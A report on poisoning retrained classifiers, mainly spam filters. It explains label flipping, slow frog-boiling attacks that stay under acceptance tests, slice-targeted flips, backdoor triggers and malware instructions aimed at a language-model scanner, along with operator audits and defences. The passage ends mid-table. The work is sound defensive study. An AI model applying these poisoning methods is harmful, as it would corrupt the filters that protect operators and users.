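# Label-flipping and frog-boiling attacks on models that are retrained

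## How retraining gives outsiders influence over a model

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from the examples it is trained on. Organisations regularly retrain many of their models, including spam filters, malware scanners and intrusion detectors, because the things these models classify keep changing. Much of the new data comes from people outside the organisation who send mail, upload files or click a "report" button, and some of them have an interest in what the next model will do. Poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data, labels or model updates to change what a model learns.

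Label flipping is poisoning that changes the labels of training examples but not the inputs. Frog boiling is poisoning in many steps, each small enough for the operator to accept, that add up over time.

### One retraining round

A hypothetical mail provider runs one spam filter for all its users and retrains it every week on 100,000 messages, labelled partly by the users' own spam reports. This arrangement is ordinary. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed a similar one in 2008 when they attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter. In their scenario, an organisation trains the filter on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it periodically, for instance weekly, to keep up with changes in spam and legitimate mail.

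In each retraining round, the operator at this provider draws 100,000 messages from the training window, which is the period of past mail that the round uses. A user's click on "report spam" or "not spam" labels a message as spam or legitimate. If nobody clicked, the message keeps the current filter's label. The operator then filters out duplicates, damaged messages and reports from accounts that look fake, and trains a new model on what is left. Next, the operator tests the model on messages kept out of training, ideally a trusted set, whose labels staff have verified and outsiders cannot alter. If the new model does well enough compared with last week's, the operator deploys it. The filtering rule and the test before deployment are both acceptance tests, which are checks used to determine whether to accept a new example, update or model.

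Real systems use outsiders' labels in this way. *The War Against Spam*, an early account of filtering at Gmail by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes statistics on each sender that combine automatic classification with users' clicks on the two buttons. The part of the system that learned new rules also relied heavily on users' reports. The imaginary provider also has a feedback loop, because the deployed model supplies the default labels for next week's mail. A mistake in one round can therefore produce wrong labels in the next.

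An attacker can influence a retrained spam filter by sending it mail, without access to the provider's machines. Nelson and colleagues consider several ways of choosing training mail, and none of them excludes the attacker. The attacker's messages enter the training set if the operator trains on everything, and also if staff label mail by hand, in which case they are correctly labeled as spam. Even an operator who trains only on the filter's mistakes may include them, since an attacker can try to write messages that the current filter gets wrong.

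An attacker can corrupt a model even when every training label is correct, as the "dictionary attack" described by Nelson and colleagues shows. The attacker sends spam packed with words that occur in legitimate mail. After training on it, the filter counts those words as signs of spam and starts to block legitimate messages. With 101 such messages in a training set of about 10,000, accuracy fell so far that Nelson and colleagues judged the filter useless to most users.

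The poisoning budget is the number or share of training examples that an attacker can alter or add. Here it was 1%, which for the imaginary provider would be 1,000 messages a week. But the attack messages were so long that, at a budget of 2%, they contained between six and seven times as many words and other tokens as the whole original dataset. A budget counted in messages can therefore make an attack look smaller than it is.

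### Why the operator has to accept change

Operators cannot simply stop retraining to prevent these attacks, because the relation between inputs and correct labels changes over time even without an attack. This change is called concept drift. Taylor and colleagues report that during a dedicated campaign, such as a phishing attack on one bank's customers, the source and content of spam can change hourly. *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025), a study of filters for text messages, found that traditional models caught a far smaller share of spam when the test messages were newer than the training data, and it recommends regular retraining. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes that operators of industrial plants often retrain attack detectors on data from the running plant because the normal signals drift over time. An attacker who can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being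 collected can train the detector to overlook a real attack later.

Operators can retrain less often. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares never retraining, retraining on a schedule, and retraining only when a statistical test detects drift. Waiting for detected drift saves computation, but outsiders can still influence the model. The drift test uses data from the same senders as the training data, so someone who can poison the data may also be able to trigger retraining.

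The operator also can't simply refuse anything unfamiliar. *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, by Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, describes this difficulty in a different kind of system, a network in which each computer keeps a position in an artificial space so that the distance between two positions predicts the delay between two machines. A computer has to accept some updates from its peers to work out its own position. Because conditions vary so much between networks, it has to use recent history to judge which updates are plausible. An attacker who supplies part of that history can therefore widen the range of updates the computer will accept.

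The mail provider is in the same position. Suppose it rejects any new model whose share of blocked mail differs by more than two percentage points from last week's. A model that shifts the share by one point passes, and the new share becomes the baseline for the following week. After ten such shifts in the same direction, the filter has moved ten points without breaking the rule. A tighter limit would slow this down, but it would also reject good models whenever spam really does change.

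### What the attacker alters, and how fast

Label flipping is one kind of alteration an attacker can make, while frog boiling is a way of spreading any alteration over time. An attack can use either or both.

Spammers have tried to influence Gmail's filter through label flipping alone. Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly report masses of spam as "not spam" to shift the filter. He counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The false reports came in bursts, and the spam itself needed no special wording. Bursztein does not claim that any of these attempts succeeded, so they are good evidence that attackers try label flipping but don't show how well it works.

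*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) describes a frog-boiling attack on a detector that learns without labels. The detector learns the normal pattern of traffic in a backbone network from one week's measurements and raises an alarm when the next week's traffic departs from it. The attacker controls one point in the network and adds junk traffic there, a little more each week, until the learned pattern has stretched enough for a later flood of traffic to pass as normal.

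A spammer can combine label-flipping and frog-boiling against the mail provider. He controls a few hundred accounts and has them mark 20 of his messages as "not spam" in the first week, 40 in the second, and so on up to 200 in the tenth. Each of these messages gets a flipped label, and the weekly number rises by only 20, or 0.02% of the training set.

| | Attacker alters labels | Attacker leaves labels alone |
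|---|---|---|
| In one go, or in bursts | False "not spam" reports at Gmail (Bursztein) | Spam packed with ordinary words (Nelson and colleagues) |
| In small steps over many rounds | "Not spam" reports that grow by 20 a week (imaginary provider) | Junk traffic that grows every week (Rubinstein and colleagues) |

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies a model that learns a sequence of *T* tasks. It describes the attacker partly by *K*, the number of tasks the attacker can poison, and *M*, the budget for each attack. An attack is "frequent" if *K* grows in proportion to *T*, and "bounded" if *M* grows more slowly than *T*. If we treat each retraining round as a task, a frog-boiling attacker has a large *K* and keeps *M* small. But *K* and *M* do not capture the acceptance test, which is the reason the attacker goes slowly.

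NIST defines label flipping slightly more broadly than this report does, also counting new examples that the attacker creates with wrong labels. In practice, the two kinds of attack often overlap. For example, the Gmail spammers presumably sent much of the mail that they then misreported.

The name "frog boiling" has two sources, both drawing on the popular story of a frog that jumps out of hot water but stays in a pot that warms slowly. At Berkeley, Rubinstein and colleagues described "Boiling Frog" strategies against traffic detectors in 2008. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* followed in 2009 with "Stealthy Boiling Frog attacks", which need less junk traffic but take somewhat longer. That same year, Chan-Tin and colleagues at Minnesota published their "frog-boiling" attack on network coordinates. They credit the analogy to a colleague, Eugene Vasserman, and don't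 cite the Berkeley traffic papers, so the two groups may well have chosen it independently. A later poster by Seibert, Nita-Rotaru and colleagues, *Securing Application-Level Topology Estimation Networks*, gives the definition closest to a retraining pipeline: an attacker abuses a detector's re-learning by making small, gradual changes until the detector accepts bad behaviour as good.

### What the attacker wants

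Poisoning affects different measurements depending on its aim. A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the filter classifies correctly, and recall is the share of spam that it catches. Suppose the provider tests its filter on 10,000 messages, of which 4,000 are spam. The filter catches 3,800 of the spam messages, leaving 200 false negatives, and blocks 30 of the 6,000 legitimate messages, which are false positives. Its accuracy is therefore 97.7% and its recall is 95%.

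Some attackers want to raise the overall error rate. The dictionary attack does this by causing false positives. The spam filter blocks so much legitimate mail that users turn it off, and then they see all the spam. NIST says that attackers may need to flip the labels on a large percentage of the training data to do this much damage, and that operators can usually detect damage this large with standard metrics.

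Other attackers want errors on one slice, a subset of inputs with something in common, such as mail from one sender. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep rival bids from reaching a client. He sends the client spam containing the names of the rival companies, their products and their employees, and after retraining the filter is more likely to block the real bids. The attack is even easier if the attacker controls labels. According to NIST, the attacker then only needs to insert several examples with the label they want.

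Damage of this kind barely changes the overall figures. Suppose that 50 of the 4,000 spam messages in the provider's test imitate a particular bank, and that the filter caught 48 of them (96%) before an attack and catches none afterward. Overall accuracy falls only from 97.7% to 97.2%, and overall recall from 95% to 93.8%, which could be normal weekly variation.

A backdoor is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output when the input contains a particular trigger, so the attacker creates the slice of inputs that is affected. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) describe the usual method in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*. The attacker adds training examples that contain the trigger, such as an odd phrase in the footer of a message, and gives them the label the attacker wants. The model learns to associate the trigger with that label. The operator's test cannot reveal the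 rule if none of its messages contain the phrase.

The remaining aim is to move the model towards a chosen state. Bursztein calls one version "model skewing", in which the attacker tries to shift the boundary between what the classifier treats as good and as bad. The Minnesota attack is a purer case, in which the attacker picks a point in the coordinate space and draws the victims' positions towards it. This attacker cares about how far the model still is from the target, and may care very little about the error rate along the way. This aim overlaps with the previous one, since people usually want a model in a particular state to cause some later error. Frog boiling suits this aim well because every accepted step brings the model closer to a fixed target.

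### Honest mistakes

Many labels are wrong even when nobody has tampered with them. One user reports a newsletter as spam while another wants it, and many users never report anything. These errors are also unevenly spread. Taylor and colleagues consider a new kind of spam that fewer than half of its recipients report. Unless the operator samples carefully, most copies can enter the training set labelled as legitimate mail. The wrong labels are then all on one kind of mail, and they all favour the spammer.

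This is honest label noise, and a single noisy label looks exactly like a flipped one. In an attack, though, somebody chose which labels to get wrong, and that choice may show in where the wrong labels fall, who supplied them and how their number changes from week to week. If 3% of the provider's labels, or 3,000 messages, are honest mistakes, the spammer's 200 false reports in the tenth week would be easy to miss in the total. But if his domain accounts for only 250 messages in the training set, those 200 reports determine what the filter learns about it.

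Drift also makes poisoning harder to identify. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning attacks on models for networks of connected devices, the experimenters ran a standard drift detector while flipping labels. The detector's alarms did not clearly overlap with the altered examples, and the study warns against treating drift as conclusive proof of poisoning.

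## Finding who can change the training data and labels

An operator who looks only at the data may not be able to tell poisoning from honest mistakes or drift. It is easier to work out who can add examples or labels to the next retraining round, how many they can add, and how quickly, and the operator can do this before any attack.

### Auditing each source

The audit begins with separate lists of input sources and label sources, which often differ. For example, anyone can send mail to the imaginary provider's users, but only account holders can click on it. The label list should include labels stored from earlier rounds, since employees and contractors with database access could alter them. For each source, the operator asks who can write to it, how many examples one party can supply per round, and how soon those examples reach training.

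Suppose the mail provider has added some sources of labels since it began. It pays crowd workers, who label items one at a time through an online platform. It takes lists of malicious links from a shared threat-intelligence service, where many organisations pool what they know about attacks. It also sends some hard cases to a language model that it rents from another company. Its audit might look like this:

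| Source of labels | Labels per week | Who can influence them | Most from one party | Shortest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' clicks | 15,000 | Anyone who opens an account | 20 per account | Minutes |
| Deployed filter's own verdicts | 76,000 | Anyone who influenced an earlier round | No limit | One round |
| Crowd workers | 4,000 | 40 people on the platform | 100 per worker | Three days |
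| Threat-intelligence service | 3,000 | Anyone who submits a link to it | No limit | Hours |
| Outside language model | 2,000 | Its vendor, and anyone whose mail it reads | All 2,000 | Hours |

The limit of 20 clicks applies to each account, so one person with several accounts can exceed it. Bursztein describes black-market forums that routinely sell accounts and internet addresses, and he attributes much of this trade to limits on how often one account can act. He also reports an attack that didn't need fake accounts, in which a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to sink the ranking of CNN's app. The audit should therefore treat everyone who might act together as "one party".

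To find the most training examples a party can supply, the operator multiplies the number of accounts by the clicks allowed per account and by the share of clicked messages that enter training. A spammer with 300 accounts can make 6,000 clicks a week. If the provider trains on every clicked message, all 6,000 reach the training set. If it samples one in ten, about 600 do. Those 600 are only 0.6% of the set, but a slice such as mail imitating one bank might contain just 500 messages. The operator should therefore repeat the calculation for each slice an attacker might target.

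A delay before training gives people time to check changes to the data. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, describes frontrunning, an attack that exploits a short delay. Wikipedia takes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times. Someone who edits a page just before the snapshot can get the edit into the published copy before other editors undo it. The guidance cites an analysis in which attackers could have poisoned as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, and it recommends taking snapshots of pages in random order or freezing edits long enough to review them.

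The mail provider has the same weakness if its training set always closes at midnight on Sunday. A spammer who clicks at 11:50 gives the provider ten minutes to notice. If the provider waited three days before using any click, other recipients could report the same messages and staff could close fake accounts. But the filter would learn about new spam three days later.

A source can also change after the operator has checked it. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired domain on the list controls what later users download from it. According to the NSA guidance, gaining enough control for an effective attack often costs roughly $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. An operator who uses such a list needs a hash for each item, a short code computed from the file's contents, to detect whether someone has changed it.

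An operator that uses crowd workers should ask whether they can choose what to label. A dishonest worker who receives 100 messages at random out of 4,000 will see few from any particular sender. If the platform lets workers choose their messages, a dishonest one can pick all 100 from one slice of the data. The provider could send each message to three workers and use the majority label, so that two would have to collude to change it, but this fails if one person holds several accounts.

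On shared services, inputs and their labels come from different sources. NIST notes that attackers can submit files to threat-intelligence platforms, where anti-virus signatures or other outside methods then provide the labels. An operator who downloads the labeled files controls neither the submissions nor the labeling.

An attacker may be able to influence an outside language model through the messages it reads. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE, includes malware named Skynet. Its maker hid instructions in the file that might have stopped a language model from reporting it as malware. The instructions failed on the models that the security firm Check Point tested, but if they had worked, they would have produced a wrong label without access to the labelling system. The model's vendor can also shift every label at once by updating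 the model, so the provider should record the model version beside each label.

The same questions apply when users vote on a chatbot's answers, or when participants in federated learning train on their own data and send model updates instead of examples.

### Two loops that prolong an attack

The deployed filter's own verdicts are the largest source in the provider's table. Training a model on an earlier model's labels is called self-training, and it can keep an attack going after the attacker stops.

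The spammer in the earlier example had 250 messages from his domain in the tenth week's training set, and his accounts marked 200 of them "not spam". Suppose the next filter learns to deliver the domain's mail, and he then stops marking messages. In the eleventh week, recipients report 25 of his 250 messages as spam. Nobody marks the other 225, so they enter training with the label the filter gave them, "legitimate". Nine in ten of the labels on this domain are now wrong, even though the spammer made no false reports that week, and a filter that follows the majority will deliver his mail again.

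To fix this, the provider would have to find and remove both the original 200 false reports and the labels that the corrupted filter produced, because those labels no longer depend on the reports. The same process helps a frog-boiling attacker. Each time the filter moves a little, it relabels borderline mail to match its new position, so the attacker can use his next clicks to move it further instead of holding it in place.

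Outsiders can exploit semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on both labelled and unlabelled examples, even if they can't set any labels. NIST describes targeted attacks in which the attacker alters a small fraction of the unlabelled examples to change the model's prediction on chosen inputs.

Selective labelling is a separate loop, in which the model's decision determines whether an example ever receives a true label. Users can report spam that reaches their inbox because they see it. They rarely correct the label on a legitimate message that the filter blocked, since few people search their spam folders, and they can't correct it if the provider rejected the message outright.

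If messages that nobody corrects keep the filter's verdict as their training label, a contractor can more easily poison a client's spam filter against rival bids. Suppose the rivals send 40 legitimate messages a week and the filter has learned to block them. Nobody clicks "not spam", so all 40 enter the next training set labelled as spam, and the filter keeps learning to block them. The provider might try to prevent this by training only on messages that somebody has marked as spam or not spam, but the 40 messages would then disappear from training. The contractor's original spam would eventually drop out of the training window too, but he could keep the attack going with a few new messages a week, because no correct labels would outweigh them.

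The damage may also not show up in the provider's statistics. If the provider estimates false positives by counting "not spam" clicks, the estimate won't rise when the filter blocks mail that nobody sees.

The two loops therefore favour different attackers. When a spammer gets his mail delivered, users may report it, and enough reports can weaken the self-training loop. A contractor who gets mail blocked hides the evidence from users, so their reports may never reveal it.

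To correct the second kind of mistake, the provider has to obtain true labels for some of the mail it blocks. It could deliver a random sample with a warning and ask the recipients to label it, but a 1% sample would include one of the rivals' 40 weekly messages only about once every two and a half weeks. The provider would do better to sample at least one message from every established sender whose mail the filter has recently begun to block.

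### What the attacker knows and controls

An attacker's strength depends on how well he can predict what his examples will do, as well as on his access. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) describes attackers along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL. "Features" are the properties of an input that the attacker knows the model uses. "Algorithm" is the learning method he uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the victim's. "Instances" are the labelled training examples available to him. "Leverage" is the set of properties used by the model that he can change.

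The first three affect how well the attacker can test his attack in advance. He trains his own copy of the model with whatever he has and designs his examples against it. The less the copy resembles the real model, the more likely he is to misjudge how the examples will affect the real one. Leverage limits what each example can do, so an attacker who can change only some of the features may have to add more examples.

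FAIL has no dimension for labels, and Suciu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't set them. For instance, a malware author can submit a file, but the detector's engineers decide whether to label it malicious. At the mail provider, users' clicks become labels, so the table needs a row for labels. It also needs a row for volume, which Suciu and colleagues treat as a separate constraint on the attack.

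| Dimension | What the operator asks | Spammer with 300 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Which properties does he know the filter uses? | Words, links and sending domain, but not the exact reputation score |
| Algorithm | How well can he imitate the filter? | Roughly; he can train a common type of filter and test messages by mailing his own accounts |
| Instances | Which training examples does he have? | His own mail and whatever else reaches his accounts |
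| Leverage | Which properties can he change? | Wording, links and domain directly; reputation through clicks |
| Labels (added) | Which labels can he set? | Those on mail that reaches his accounts |
| Volume (added) | How many can he supply per round? | Up to 6,000 clicks |

As the entry on reputation shows, operators should consider whether an attacker can change a feature indirectly. In an example from Suciu and colleagues, someone who posts tweets to change how often certain words appear also changes any feature based on the number of tweets. Similarly, the spammer can't edit his domain's reputation score, but "not spam" clicks may raise it. Operators shouldn't assume that a feature is safe because it is secret or because their own system calculates it.

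The labels row probably matters most, though an attack can succeed without any control over labels. StingRay, an attack built by Suciu and colleagues, starts with examples that resemble the target but already have the label the attacker wants. It alters them slightly to look more like the target, discards any that would noticeably harm the attacker's copy of the model, and continues until that copy misclassifies the target. They report that it was effective against an image classifier, an Android malware detector, and systems that predict software exploits and data breaches. But NIST notes that StingRay requires control of a large fraction of the training set, while an attacker who can set labels may need only several examples. If the audit finds a source through which outsiders set labels, that source deserves attention even if it supplies little data.

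### Attacks on Gmail, VirusTotal and Tay

There is good evidence that outsiders have attacked labels at Gmail. Bursztein described spammers' mass "not spam" reports in 2018. He was in a position to know, because he was then leading Google's anti-abuse research, according to the notice for his talk *How to Successfully Harness Machine Learning to Combat Fraud and Abuse*. However, he does not give the number of false reports or explain how Google told malicious reports from mistaken ones. A spammer who added a few false reports each week would not have produced bursts like those at Gmail, so we can't judge from his account how common frog boiling is.

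The VirusTotal case is harder to assess. VirusTotal runs uploaded files through many companies' malware scanners. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks files and demands payment. They traced it to many near-identical samples uploaded within a short time. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, the samples all had the same compile time, and someone had used a tool called metame to turn one original file into many variants. The entry *added VirusTotal case-study*, which credits McAfee's Christiaan Beek, reports that several vendors classified the variants as this ransomware even though most of the variants wouldn't run.

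According to that entry, the samples also poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to identify the family. The entry includes no measurements of any model before and after the poisoning, so the damage is inferred. The motive is unclear too, since PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, a copy of the ATLAS record, lists the actor as unknown. The case appears in several databases, but they aren't independent confirmation, because AVID took it from ATLAS and credits the same McAfee team. Still, the case gives good reason to think that outsiders can get doubtful labels into a shared service. An operator who trusted any label that several vendors agreed on would have accepted these.

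Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter, on 23 March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft shut it down. MITRE lists the case as "Tay Poisoning", names 4chan users as the attackers, and says that conversations could directly influence Tay through its machine learning. Microsoft partly supported this account in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, saying that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability and that the company had expected Tay to improve through contact with more people.

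But the statement did not explain how the attack worked, as PCWorld pointed out. Many people believed that telling Tay to "repeat after me" made it both repeat the phrase and learn it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reported that some of the offensive posts came from such requests, while others were "organic". The BBC's *Tay* attributed the chatbot's views to "nurture, not nature", which implies that it learned them.

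For an audit, it matters whether Tay only repeated what people typed or also learned from it. If it only repeated it, nobody altered its training data, and blocking the repeat command would have solved the problem. If it learned, strangers' input changed the model in less than a day. The offensive posts that were not repeats are some evidence of learning, but Tay could have produced them from material it absorbed before its release. The case is therefore weak evidence of poisoning through retraining, although there is solid evidence of a coordinated attack on the chatbot.

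More recently, Trend Micro, a security company, says it submitted an ATLAS case based on a "real-world data poisoning attack" against a model running in the cloud. This description is the company's own, and it focuses on the infrastructure that stores and runs models. The case is therefore a reason to include that infrastructure in the audit, but it adds little to the evidence on label flipping.

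### What official guidance asks of operators

NIST says on its website that the guidance in NIST AI 100-2 E2025 is voluntary. Most of the document classifies attacks. NIST calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against. As defenses, it suggests that developers control access to training data, clean and validate the data, and keep verifiable records of where it came from and whether anyone has changed it.

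The joint guidance of May 2025, an NSA document, is more specific. It says that operators need to verify and validate whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and that they should protect that data to the same standard as the original training data and clean it before every training run. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the announcement from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, encourages defence contractors, federal agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and others to review the guidance.

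For record-keeping, the document recommends a cryptographically signed ledger that lets people add entries but not erase them. Anyone who revises the data should sign the revision. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the operator should stop the run and audit the whole database.

At the mail provider, each ledger entry could record the message, the label, the time, and the account or model version that supplied the label. If staff later discover that one spammer controls 300 accounts, they can find every label those accounts supplied. The ledger doesn't show whether a label was correct, because a false "not spam" click from a real account still produces an accurate entry.

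The document's advice on telling drift from attack, that gradual changes are more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack, is less useful against frog boiling. It may well be true on average, since drift is common and the attacks Google noticed came in bursts. But an operator who investigated only abrupt changes would miss the spammer who adds 20 false reports a week.

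## Estimating the damage from flipped labels

The mail provider knows from its audit roughly how many labels an outsider can set. The spammer with 300 accounts can make 6,000 clicks a week, enough to label 6% of the training set. Their effect on the next filter depends mostly on which messages he labels. If he scatters 6,000 false labels at random over all the mail, they might do very little, but 201 aimed at one sender may be enough to get that sender's spam delivered.

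### Random flips

Take all the messages that look alike to the filter, and let *p* be the share of them that really are spam. This share can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, since a phrase like "your invoice is attached" appears in both kinds of mail. Now suppose someone flips a share *f* of all labels at random, in both directions. One of these messages carries a spam label if it is spam and keeps its label, which has probability (1 − *f*)*p*, or if it is legitimate and someone flips its label, which has probability *f*(1 − *p*). The filter learns the sum:

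learned probability of spam = (1 − *f*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (1 − 2*f*)*p*

If the filter blocks anything that is more likely than not to be spam, its ideal boundary is at *p* = 0.5. The formula gives a learned probability of 0.5 at that point whatever *f* is, so flipping labels doesn't move the boundary. With *f* = 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a true probability of 0.6 becomes 0.58, and the filter still blocks both. Its decisions stay the same as long as *f* is below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the filter blocks messages that are probably legitimate and lets through those that are probably spam.

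The result assumes that the flips don't depend on what is in the messages, that the model is flexible enough to fit the learned probabilities, and that it has ample data. If the data needs a curved boundary and the model can only draw a straight one, it can't fit the data exactly, and random flips can change where it puts the line.

The assumption about data probably fails most often. Random flips shrink the gap between the learned probability and one half by a factor of 1 − 2*f*, but they don't shrink the chance variation in a small sample. To detect the same difference as reliably as with correct labels, the provider needs about 1/(1 − 2*f*)² times as many examples, which is 1.6 times as many at *f* = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. Random flips therefore do most of their harm to rare kinds of mail. If one kind of spam occurs only five times in the training set and *f* is 0.2,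 the chance that at least three of the five labels are wrong is about 6%. With 25 copies, the chance that most labels are wrong is below 0.1%.

In small experiments, random label flips have sometimes barely changed a model's error and sometimes raised it by several percentage points. In 2012 Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, flipped 20 of 100 training labels at random. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained to find the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. On artificial data with a straight boundary, the error of a linear SVM rose only from 1.8% to 1.9%. On data with a curved boundary, which a linear SVM can't fit, it rose from 23.5% to 28.8%.

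Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, found more damage from fewer wrong labels. They trained a small neural network on seven datasets, with 100 to 300 training examples each, and poisoned 10% of the data with randomly mislabelled examples. Mean accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. On Spambase, a public collection of emails, it fell from 88% to 82%. This is consistent with the formula, because a few hundred examples are not ample data, and a neural network can bend its boundary around individual wrong labels. The provider has 100,000 messages, so its overall accuracy should fall less than in these tests.

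For the boundary to stay in place, the filter's cut-off must also be 0.5. Mail providers have good reason to set it higher, since blocking a real message is usually worse than delivering a spam one. Suppose the filter blocks a message only when its learned probability of being spam exceeds 0.9. With 5% of labels flipped at random, the true probability has to exceed 0.944 for the message to be blocked. With 10% flipped, the learned probability never exceeds 0.9, even for certain spam, so the filter blocks nothing. The flips don't change which messages look most like spam, so the provider can fix this by choosing a new cut-off on its trusted set after each round.

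### Flips in one direction

A spammer has no reason to flip labels both ways. He wants spam labelled as legitimate, so let *f* now be the share of spam labels that he flips, again at random. Legitimate mail keeps its labels, and the learned probability becomes (1 − *f*)*p*. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 then blocks a message only if

*p* > 1 / (2(1 − *f*))

With *f* = 0.3, the filter blocks a message only if its true probability of being spam, *p*, exceeds 0.714 instead of 0.5, so all the spam between those two values now gets through. The filter still blocks obvious spam, such as a message with *p* = 0.99, until *f* reaches about 0.495. The damage therefore depends on how much of the provider's spam is borderline. The provider can determine this from its current filter's scores on the trusted set, if those scores are accurate.

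The spammer would need many false labels to reach *f* = 0.3. If 40,000 of the 100,000 training messages are spam, he would need 12,000, twice what he can supply. His 6,000 clicks would raise *f* to 0.15 and the cut-off to 0.588. If the provider trains on only one in ten clicked messages, about 600 of his labels enter the training set and the cut-off moves to 0.508, a change nobody would notice. He also can't spread his clicks evenly over all spam, since he can only click on mail that reaches his accounts.

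A high cut-off makes this attack easier too. At a cut-off of 0.9, flipping a tenth of the spam labels, or 4,000, is enough in theory to stop the filter from blocking anything. The provider would notice this immediately when testing the filter before deployment.

Honest mistakes also shift the filter's cut-off in both directions, usually by different amounts. If a share *f* of spam is labelled legitimate and a share *g* of legitimate mail is labelled spam, the filter learns a spam probability of *g* + (1 − *f* − *g*)*p*, where *p* is the true probability, and blocks a message when *p* exceeds (0.5 − *g*)/(1 − *f* − *g*). With 10% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail mislabelled, the cut-off is 0.545 even without an attack. Staff can estimate both shares by relabelling a random sample of the training set. The same formulas apply to other labels with two values, including votes for one of two chatbot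 answers.

### Flips on one slice

The spammer does far better if he concentrates his flips on one slice of the mail, such as messages from one sending domain. Suppose that the slice contains 400 of the 100,000 messages and that all 400 are spam. He flips 201 of their labels to legitimate, which is 0.2% of the training labels, and leaves 199 labelled as spam. A filter that follows the majority label in each slice then delivers all the mail in this one. If new mail has the same mix, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.4 percentage points, because the slice is 0.4% of the mail.

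Spread over all 40,000 spam messages, the same 201 flips would move the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.5025.

Several details change the count, and an operator should work them out for each slice that an attacker might want:

- With a cut-off of 0.9, the spammer only needs to bring the share of spam labels down to 90%, so about 40 flips are enough.
- If honest mistakes have already mislabelled 160 of the 400 messages, he needs only 41 more. New kinds of spam are exposed in this way because, as Taylor and colleagues pointed out, fewer than half of the recipients may report them.
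- If he can't change existing labels and has to add new messages with false labels, he needs 401 instead of 201. A flip counts twice, since it removes a spam label and adds a legitimate one.

If each account makes 20 clicks and every clicked message enters training, the spammer in the audit needs 11 of their 300 accounts for 201 flips and 21 for 401 additions.

The majority count assumes that the filter can distinguish the slice from other mail and classifies it separately. A filter that uses the sending domain as a feature can do this. One that uses only words may not, because the same words appear in thousands of other messages with correct labels, and those outweigh the 201 flips. The damage can also spread beyond the slice if the flips lead the filter to treat a common spam phrase as harmless, and overall accuracy could then fall by more than 0.4 points. The majority count is therefore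 a starting estimate, and the provider has to retrain a copy of the filter on the flipped labels to measure the actual damage.

### Searching for the worst flips

Choosing which labels to flip is harder when the attacker isn't targeting one slice. He has a fixed budget and wants the flips that do the most damage to the whole model. Xiao and colleagues set this out as a two-level problem. For training examples numbered 1 to *n*, *z*ᵢ is 1 if the attacker flips label *i* and 0 otherwise. Each flip has a cost *c*ᵢ, and the total budget is *C*.

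Outer level: choose the *z*ᵢ to maximise the trained model's loss on test examples, with *c*₁*z*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*z*ₙ ≤ *C*.

Inner level: the trained model is whichever model fits the flipped labels best.

"Loss" is a number that grows as the model's outputs move away from the correct labels. Each set of flips produces a different model, so the attacker would have to train a model for every set to find the one that raises the loss most. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels to flip among 300 examples. Xiao and colleagues tried an exhaustive search on a 12-core workstation and gave up after a month.

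A defender can use the costs *c*ᵢ to represent how hard each label is to flip, although Xiao and colleagues set them all to 1 in their experiments. At the mail provider, the spammer can flip the label on a message in one of his own accounts with one click, but he can't change a label that staff set, so its cost is in effect infinite. The formulation also covers attacks on a slice, in which the attacker measures the loss only on that slice. The resulting flips will usually lie in or near it.

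Researchers have found several ways to avoid the search. In an early one, published in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov judged candidate flips by the resulting error on separate validation data. They also proposed a correction that makes SVMs less sensitive to wrong labels. The following year, Xiao and colleagues attacked an SVM that used this correction. It withstood random flips but still lost a lot of accuracy to flips chosen to do damage.

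Xiao and colleagues replaced the original problem with the easier one of finding flipped labels that strongly contradict the original model's predictions but match the new model's. Their program alternates between training the SVM with the flips held fixed and picking better flips with the SVM held fixed. It allows fractions of a flip to keep the calculation easy. It usually settles after five to ten repetitions, then flips the labels with the largest fractions until the budget runs out. On 300 examples this took about three seconds.

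They compared the method with three simple rules for choosing which labels to flip. The first flips labels at random. The second starts with the examples nearest the boundary, as a careless labeller might, and the third starts with those furthest from it, as a malicious labeller might. The error rates below are for their artificial data after 20 of 100 labels were flipped. The RBF kernel is a setting that lets an SVM draw curved boundaries.

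| Data and model | No flips | Random | Nearest first | Furthest first | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
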